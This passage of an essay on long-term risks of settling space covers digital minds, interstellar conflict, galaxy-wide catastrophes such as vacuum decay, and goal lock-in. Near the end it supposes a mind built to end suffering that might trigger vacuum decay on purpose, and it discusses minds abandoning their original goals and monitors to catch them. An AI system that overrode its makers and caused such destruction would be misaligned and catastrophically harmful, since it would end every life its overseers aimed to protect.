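Evolution gives some reason to expect k to exceed 1 in animals. A serious injury can end an animal's chance of reproducing, while no single meal can do it nearly as much good, so the worst pains may be stronger than the greatest pleasures. But Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that this is weak evidence about minds that engineers could design, whose pleasures could be as strong as their pains. The case for a large w has to come from ethics. Some philosophers believe that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, which makes w infinite. Others think that a miserable person's existence is a harm but a happy person's absence is no loss, so an empty universe would be better than one containing any miserable lives. People who reject these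 views can still worry about s-risks, because a universe with more misery than happiness is worse than an empty one on almost any view.

### Minds whose claims would outweigh ours

Most of these minds would be digital, so the scale of the problem depends on whether software can feel anything. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts in AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields in February and March 2025. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. The median expert gave a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle and these chances that someone would have created one by a given year:

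| Year | Median probability |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

The experts were then told to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. Their median estimates suggested that within five years of its creation, digital minds could have as much capacity for well-being and suffering as a billion people. They disagreed on whether these lives would be good or bad overall, though they leaned slightly towards good. They expected the public to underestimate how much such minds could feel.

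Caviola and Saad warn that people who take digital minds seriously were probably more likely to take part. They also cite a separate survey of AI researchers and the American public, in which the median respondent in each group gave a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2050. This agreement lends some support to the dates, but not to the claim that such minds are possible, because no one knows how to test a computer for experience.

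In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021), Shulman and Bostrom considered digital minds that could get far more well-being than people from the same resources. They called these minds super-beneficiaries. Such a mind could run on very little electricity, live through a thousand subjective years in one of ours, or feel pleasures beyond any human's. If resources should go wherever they produce the most well-being, these minds should get all of them, leaving none for people. The philosopher Robert Nozick had imagined such a creature, the utility monster, as an objection to utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that engineers might build one. Most of the experts Caviola and Saad surveyed doubted that minds with more than a thousand times the human capacity for well-being would contribute much to the total within ten years of the first digital mind.

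Shulman and Bostrom thought that super-beneficiaries and people could both do very well by sharing. If super-beneficiaries received 99.99% of the resources and people received 0.01%, total well-being would be almost as high as if people received nothing. For a civilisation that used the whole output of the Sun, 0.01% would still be about two billion times as much power as humanity used in 2025. But a mind whose only goal was to maximize total well-being would take that 0.01% too, so its makers would have to give it another reason to leave people their share.

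## Whether many distant minds would be safer or more dangerous than one

If a single goal spread to every star and turned out to be wrong, no one with a different goal would be left to correct it. Many independent minds would at least make different mistakes. People often give a similar reason for leaving Earth. An article by Torres in Nautilus quotes Elon Musk, who wants life on several planets in case something catastrophic happens here. It also cites the physicist Stephen Hawking, who thought humanity could face extinction if it did not settle space within a century.

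This reasoning is sound when disasters are local and independent. If each of N settlements has a chance p of dying out in a given century, the chance that all of them do is

p^N.

If each settlement has a 10% chance of dying out, independent of the others, the chance that all of them die out is one in 1,000 for three settlements and one in ten billion for ten. Asteroid strikes fit this pattern well, because an asteroid hits only one planet.

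The pattern breaks down if a settlement could start a disaster that destroyed all the others. Let q be the chance that a given settlement does this in a century. The chance that everyone dies is then

1 − (1 − p^N)(1 − q)^N.

With p at 10% and q at one in a million, the results are:

| Settlements | Chance that everyone dies in a century |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% |
| 6 | 0.0007% |
| 100 | 0.01% |
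| 10,000 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |

These values of p and q are invented, but the pattern holds for any values as long as q is above zero. Beyond some number of settlements, each new one makes extinction more likely.

### Why separated settlements might fight

Torres argued in the journal *Futures* in 2018 that settling space could make extinction more likely. The paper drew on a book by the political scientist Daniel Deudney, *Dark Skies* (2020), which was then unpublished. Deudney paid particular attention to asteroids, since anyone who can push one away from a planet can also push one towards it. As Torres summarises the case in Nautilus, it has five steps:

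1. Settlements grow apart. They adapt to different worlds, redesign their bodies and brains, and develop their own languages and religions. Some may come to doubt that the others are conscious.
2. Settlements that can't understand one another can't trust one another. If one builds a laser for defence, its neighbour may take it for a weapon of attack and build a bigger one. Students of international relations call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even when everyone wants peace.
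3. No government can keep order between the stars. A signal to Gliese 581, about 20 light years away, takes 20 years. A ship at a quarter of the speed of light would take 82 years, and its message of safe arrival another 20.
4. Threats of retaliation don't work either. With billions of possible attackers, a victim may never find out who struck first.
5. The weapons could destroy whole civilisations, so a settlement that merely feared a future attack would have a reason to strike first.

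The first step is less certain for machines than for people, because a machine can copy its goals exactly. The third is hard to dispute. The fourth and fifth depend on what weapons can do across interstellar distances, and Torres's critics have focused on this question.

### Ćirković's reply

The astronomer Milan Ćirković answered Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He argued that war comes from natural selection, which gave people aggression, territorial instincts and loyalty to kin. Minds that copied themselves as software would have no genes to pass on, so he expected them to be much more peaceful. He put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks otherwise.

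But the security dilemma doesn't require aggression. Two minds without any territorial instinct could still attack each other if each feared that the other would strike first. To show that absurd goals would die out, Ćirković says that a machine devoted to making spaceships would easily defeat one devoted to making paperclips. This example counts against him because it describes natural selection through conflict, which these minds are supposed to have left behind.

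He is more convincing about plunder. Interstellar travel takes a lot of time and resources, defenders would have years to prepare, and they could destroy whatever the attackers came to take. Billions of undefended stars would be easier targets. But an attacker who only wanted to remove a rival would not need to bring anything home. A one-ton projectile at 99% of the speed of light carries as much energy as 130,000 one-megaton bombs. If it were launched from 20 light years away, the light from the launch would arrive only about ten weeks before the projectile. A few of these could kill everyone on a planet, but they would do much less damage to a mind spread across billions of collectors, with backup copies hidden among the comets. Such a mind could probably strike back, so threats of retaliation might deter attacks between Dyson swarms even if they failed to do so between planets.

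Ćirković also ridiculed the idea of a weapon that could destroy a galaxy. Pulling the Milky Way's stars away from one another would require about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, equivalent to the mass of more than 3,000 Suns, and would take tens of millions of years. This rules out scattering the galaxy, but killing its inhabitants might take far less energy, because a disaster that spread by itself would need only enough to start it.

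Ćirković also makes a moral objection. Enhanced people and machines would become more varied even if they all stayed on Earth, so an argument against diversity in space is also an argument against freedom on Earth. He points out that attempts to impose uniformity, from religious wars to Stalin's purges, caused some of the worst atrocities in history. That is a good reason to fear enforced uniformity, but it doesn't show how dangerous diversity is. Ćirković makes ordinary wars between stars look unlikely, particularly wars for territory, but he does much less to rule out a disaster that a single settlement could start.

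### Whether such minds could keep promises

The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that war is puzzling even between selfish states, because fighting destroys things both sides want. Both would usually do better to agree in advance on a division that reflects their strength. He thought they fail to agree partly because each has a reason to bluff about its strength, and partly because neither can trust the other to keep the bargain if the balance of power changes.

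Software might be able to solve the problem of trust. Suppose two programs play a game in which each gains by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. If each can read the other's code, a programmer can write one that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both programmers use this program, the two copies will cooperate. Neither programmer can gain by changing their copy to cheat, because the code would no longer match and the other program would cheat too. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed agreements of this kind in 2004. People can't make such agreements because they can't inspect each other's minds the way programs can read each other's code.

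But a mind 20 light years away could send a copy of code that it isn't actually running. States use inspections to check that others are keeping to arms agreements. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year. Reports from an inspector at another star would arrive decades out of date. Its hosts would also have had decades to work out how to deceive it, or to alter it if it was a program. Greater intelligence would help both the inspector and any hosts trying to cheat.

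Promises would therefore be easiest to verify before the expeditions left. Two groups could jointly design the mind for each expedition, examine every part of it, and watch it depart. The agreement would last only as long as each mind kept its original goals.

### Disasters that one settlement could start

Nick Bostrom proposed in 2019 that some level of technology will almost certainly destroy civilisation unless people take extraordinary precautions, according to the EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis*. Jordan Stone, then a doctoral student, extended this worry to space in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025). Stone argued that some disasters could destroy a civilisation of any size, and that with enough independent settlements, one will eventually cause such a disaster.

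Stone is concerned with disasters that keep spreading, here called galaxy-wide catastrophes. A nuclear war or a volcanic eruption, by contrast, would affect one planet, and a supernova only nearby stars. In a sequel, *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026), he named four galaxy-wide catastrophes as the most worrying. His earlier list also included strange matter.

| Possible catastrophe | How it would spread | What might prevent or limit it |
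|---|---|---|
| Hostile self-copying machines | they settle new stars and attack whatever they find | defences at every star |
| Strange matter, a hypothetical substance that converts ordinary matter on contact | fragments fly off and hit other worlds | it may not exist, and shields might repel it |
| Vacuum decay | a bubble expands at almost the speed of light | it may be impossible to start |
| A destructive idea | settlements send it to one another | minds that differ, or that do not communicate |
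| Faster-than-light travel | attackers arrive without warning, perhaps even before they left | it is probably impossible |

Stone also listed a hostile superintelligence, collisions with other universes, and changes to the constants of nature. He guessed that at least half of the possible catastrophes are still undiscovered. He puts the probability that any of them is real and could destroy a galactic civilisation at between 20% and 70%, "depending on the day", so it is more a statement of worry than an estimate.

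Self-copying machines are the most believable threat, because settlers would use them anyway and a hostile version might need only different instructions. But a 30-gram replicator arriving at an occupied star would face defenders who could draw on that star's power. It would have to multiply somewhere unoccupied first, and the defenders might notice it there. Stone agrees that such machines could be fairly easy to resist if they had no empty region to multiply in.

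A reader commenting on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* objected that people will almost certainly build a superintelligence before they settle other stars. It would then govern every settlement from the start, so no one could carry out a forbidden experiment. Stone replied that the first mission might leave before then, since less capable AI could make interstellar travel possible. He conceded that a superintelligence could probably send faster ships to catch up with the settlers, but they might refuse to obey it. The reader's objection also assumes that every part of the superintelligence would still want the same thing after millions of years and across thousands of light years.

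### Vacuum decay

Vacuum decay is the hardest of these catastrophes to defend against. Empty space contains fields, including the Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* compares the value of this field to a boulder at the bottom of a valley. There may be a deeper valley on the other side of a hill. If so, our vacuum is metastable, meaning it is stable against small disturbances but not against a large enough one.

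Decay would start with a tiny bubble in which the field had crossed into the deeper valley. The inside of the bubble has less energy than the space around it, but the wall takes energy to make. If the wall costs σ per unit of area and the inside releases ε per unit of volume, a bubble of radius R has a total energy of

E = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ε.

When a small bubble grows, enlarging its wall takes more energy than its interior releases, so the bubble shrinks away. Once R exceeds 2σ/ε, growing releases energy overall, and the bubble expands at almost the speed of light. Chemistry as we know it would be impossible inside, and calculations from 1980 suggest that the inside would then collapse under its own gravity. No one would have any useful warning, because the wall would arrive almost as soon as the light from it.

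Vacuum decay is extremely unlikely to happen by itself. Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz (2018) used the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, to estimate that our vacuum should last about 10¹³⁹ years, and were 95% confident that it would last more than 10⁵⁸ years.

Triggering vacuum decay on purpose seems very hard, though energy may not be the obstacle. *Destroying the universe* (2026), a forum essay, calculates that a large enough bubble in the Higgs field contains less than a kilojoule, about what a kettle uses in half a second. But someone would have to bring an enormous number of Higgs particles together in a single, perfectly timed wave that closes in on a point from every direction, whereas ordinary collisions scatter the particles they make. One possible accelerator described in the essay would be about 25 times as long as the distance to the Moon, and even that would not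 make particles in the right state. Some physicists think microscopic black holes could trigger decay more easily, while others have calculated that they could not.

The essay puts the chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger decay at about 25%. Around 10 percentage points of this come from the Higgs field, and the rest from theories of quantum gravity that no one can yet test. Experts disagree widely. For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) wrote to 105 physicists and received 20 replies. On average, the physicists gave a 45.6% chance that our vacuum is metastable, though six answered 50%, often because they thought no one could know. The researchers also asked how likely it was that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger decay, assuming the vacuum is metastable. Eleven said there was no chance,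 some because they thought the hot early universe would already have triggered it. Five gave at least 90%, reasoning that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could do anything that physics allows.

Stone and colleagues report an average of 18.8% for this second question. That can't be right, because five of the 20 people answered 90% or more, one answered 50% and one answered 10%, which makes the average at least 25.5%. Multiplying the averages for the two questions gives a chance of about 9% with the published figure and about 12% with the corrected minimum. Both results are rough, because few physicists replied and some who declined worried that journalists would use the results to attack current experiments.

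Even a successful trigger would not destroy the whole universe, because the expansion of space would keep the bubble from ever reaching the most distant galaxies. Settlers at the frontier might also escape if they moved fast enough. The model in *Destroying the universe* implies that they would have to spread faster than

v = c × e^(−T/t),

where T is how long a new settlement takes before it can trigger decay, and t is about 17 billion years, the timescale of future expansion. If T were a million years, the settlers would have to maintain more than 99.994% of the speed of light. At 99% they would escape only if T were more than about 170 million years. Everyone behind the frontier could still die.

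### What the age of the Earth tells us

The survival of life on Earth for nearly four billion years doesn't show that natural catastrophes on this scale are very rare. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) explained why in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* Only people on surviving planets can ask how rare such catastrophes are, so they would find a long history of survival even if most planets had been destroyed. We also couldn't see vacuum decay elsewhere, because it would reach us at almost the same moment as its light.

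Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of Earth's formation instead. Suppose that natural vacuum decay destroys any given region of space once every τ years on average. The chance that a region is still intact after t years is e^(−t/τ), so if τ were short, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From this date and estimates of when habitable planets formed, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years.

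Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, called this a fundamental error. An asteroid can't destroy a planet before it forms, so the danger from asteroids gives observers no reason to expect their planet to have formed early. The factor e^(−t/τ) is correct only for a catastrophe that could also have struck the region before the planet existed. Kent is right about most of the dangers Tegmark and Bostrom list, but not about vacuum decay, which could have struck at any time. Tegmark and Bostrom also had separate evidence on strange matter and black holes, since the other planets and many very old stars are still there.

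The limit therefore holds reasonably well for natural vacuum decay. Tegmark and Bostrom extended it to particle accelerators, because cosmic rays cause similar collisions far more often than people do. Their argument improved on one from 1983, which also used cosmic rays but ignored the fact that only survivors can ask the question. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) treats that history as a warning that a reassuring calculation may have left something out.

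None of this covers a civilisation that tries to do something nature never does. Cosmic rays collide a few at a time, and no natural process arranges particles into the precise wave needed to start a bubble in the Higgs field. Tegmark and Bostrom said that their limit does not generally apply to disasters that only new technology makes possible.

### A hundred billion settlements

Toby Ord, whom Stone quotes, observed that a galaxy with 100 billion settled systems would go through 100 billion centuries of this kind of risk every century. Suppose that each settlement has a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of starting a galaxy-wide catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes is

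10¹¹ × 10⁻¹² = 0.1 per century,

so the chance of at least one is about 10% per century. After a thousand years it is 63%, and after ten thousand it is 99.995%, long before a signal could cross the galaxy.

Risks that are acceptable for one planet are far too high for a settled galaxy. Ćirković mentions an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the largest unavoidable natural one, traditionally put at about one in 100 million per year. If each of 100 billion settlements ran that risk of destroying all the others, we would expect about a thousand such disasters a year.

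But this calculation treats every settlement as a separate roll of the dice, and our uncertainty isn't like that. If the laws of physics make vacuum decay impossible to trigger, it is impossible for everyone. Two cases show how much this matters:

- Decay is certainly possible, and each settlement independently has a one-in-a-trillion chance of triggering it in a century. The total for 100 billion settlements is about 10%.
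- Decay has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being possible, and if it is possible, every settlement will trigger it. The total is one in a trillion, however many settlements there are.

Someone who looked at a single settlement would see the same one-in-a-trillion risk in both cases. In general, the total chance can't exceed the chance that such a catastrophe is possible at all. If r is that chance, and each settlement would have a chance q per century if it were possible, the total over T centuries is

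r × (1 − (1 − q)^(NT)).

The table keeps the same N and q, and takes r to be 10%, in line with the survey of physicists.

| Time | Total if decay is certainly possible | Total if it has a 10% chance of being possible |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 years | 63% | 6% |
| 10,000 years | 99.995% | 10% |
| 1 million years | almost 100% | 10% |

Stone's claim that such a catastrophe seems almost inevitable is therefore too strong. It holds only if at least one kind of catastrophe is possible and no precaution reduces q enough. Including other kinds raises the upper limit on the risk, but usually by less than the sum of the probabilities that each is possible, because more than one may be possible.

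A 10% chance of losing everything would still be a disaster by any ordinary standard. But before anyone built the settlements, a hyperintelligent mind might work out whether anything could trigger decay. If it found that nothing could, r would fall almost to zero. If it found that something could, the settlements would at least know what to guard against.

### Stone's remedies

Stone thinks the danger arises only if settlements are powerful, different from one another and numerous, so removing any one of these conditions could prevent it. He doesn't favour one remedy over the others, and he thinks a superintelligence would probably replace any plan people made now.

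| Remedy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Limit the resources each settlement may own | someone far more powerful has to enforce the limit |
| Have neighbours act together against anyone who exceeds it | a few settlements could ignore the rule and combine their resources |
| Put monitors in every settlement | permanent surveillance |
| Give every settlement the same AI and goals | a single mistake spreads everywhere |
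| Move settlements permanently out of one another's reach | an enormous amount of energy |
| Send out only machines that have no goals of their own | all power stays with whoever controls them |
| Let people expand only inside virtual worlds | whoever maintains the worlds could harm them |

Limiting resources would prevent only the catastrophes that need a lot of them. Creating a bubble in the Higgs field may take less than a kilojoule of energy, so a rule against it would have to restrict the equipment instead. Such a rule would be easier to enforce if the equipment had to be millions of kilometres long, because neighbours could see it and might have time to stop its builders. It would be much harder to enforce if someone discovered a smaller design.

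The expansion of space will eventually separate groups of galaxies without anyone having to move them. Once signals can no longer pass between groups, a bubble of decayed vacuum can't either. Disasters in different groups would then be independent again, and p^N would apply to the surviving groups.

Stone's best reason for optimism is that advanced minds might agree that no one should risk destroying everything, even if they disagree about art, politics and most of morality. But if a mind's goals depend little on its intelligence, a few might not agree. Stone himself mentions one that was built to eliminate suffering and has no interest in its own survival. If it saw no other way to end suffering across the galaxy, it might trigger vacuum decay on purpose.

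### The conflict with lock-in

The dangers of divergence and lock-in can't both be at their worst, because they depend on opposite assumptions about whether goals last. Torres's settlements diverge because they can't keep their original goals, while a locked-in goal is dangerous because it never changes. If goals could last for a trillion years at every star, settlements that started with the same goal would not diverge, and no single mistake could last forever if goals drifted easily.

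A bad shared goal and minds that act independently could both be serious dangers, because a goal can control almost every settlement without controlling all of them. Suppose 100 billion settlements start with the same goal, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per century of permanently abandoning it. About 100 will abandon it each century, and about a million will have done so after a million years. The other 99.999% will still have the original goal. If that goal was bad, nearly all the harm remains, and there are also a million independent minds, any of which might start a galaxy-wide catastrophe.

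The loyal majority could watch for defectors, and each defector's neighbours would be only a few light years away. Those neighbours might be able to stop a fleet or a spread of self-replicating machines, but not an experiment that took less time than a signal takes to travel between stars. Preventing such an experiment would require several copies of the ruling mind inside every system, each able to stop the others.

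A shared goal also doesn't guarantee caution. If every settlement runs the same reckless program, either all of them will try a dangerous experiment or none will, so having many settlements gives no protection. There could also be several locked-in goals. Two founding powers might each send out machines whose goals never change. Each power would permanently control part of the galaxy, and the conflict between them might never end.

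A narrower kind of lock-in would reduce both dangers. Settlements could permanently accept a few rules, such as a ban on experiments that might trigger vacuum decay and a duty to admit monitors, while remaining free to change their other goals. Finnveden and colleagues described similar institutions, which leave chosen questions open. The rules would have to apply before the first ships left, because settlers who had never accepted them might refuse later. But no one could list every dangerous experiment in advance, so someone would need the power to add to the list, and could use that power to ban anything.
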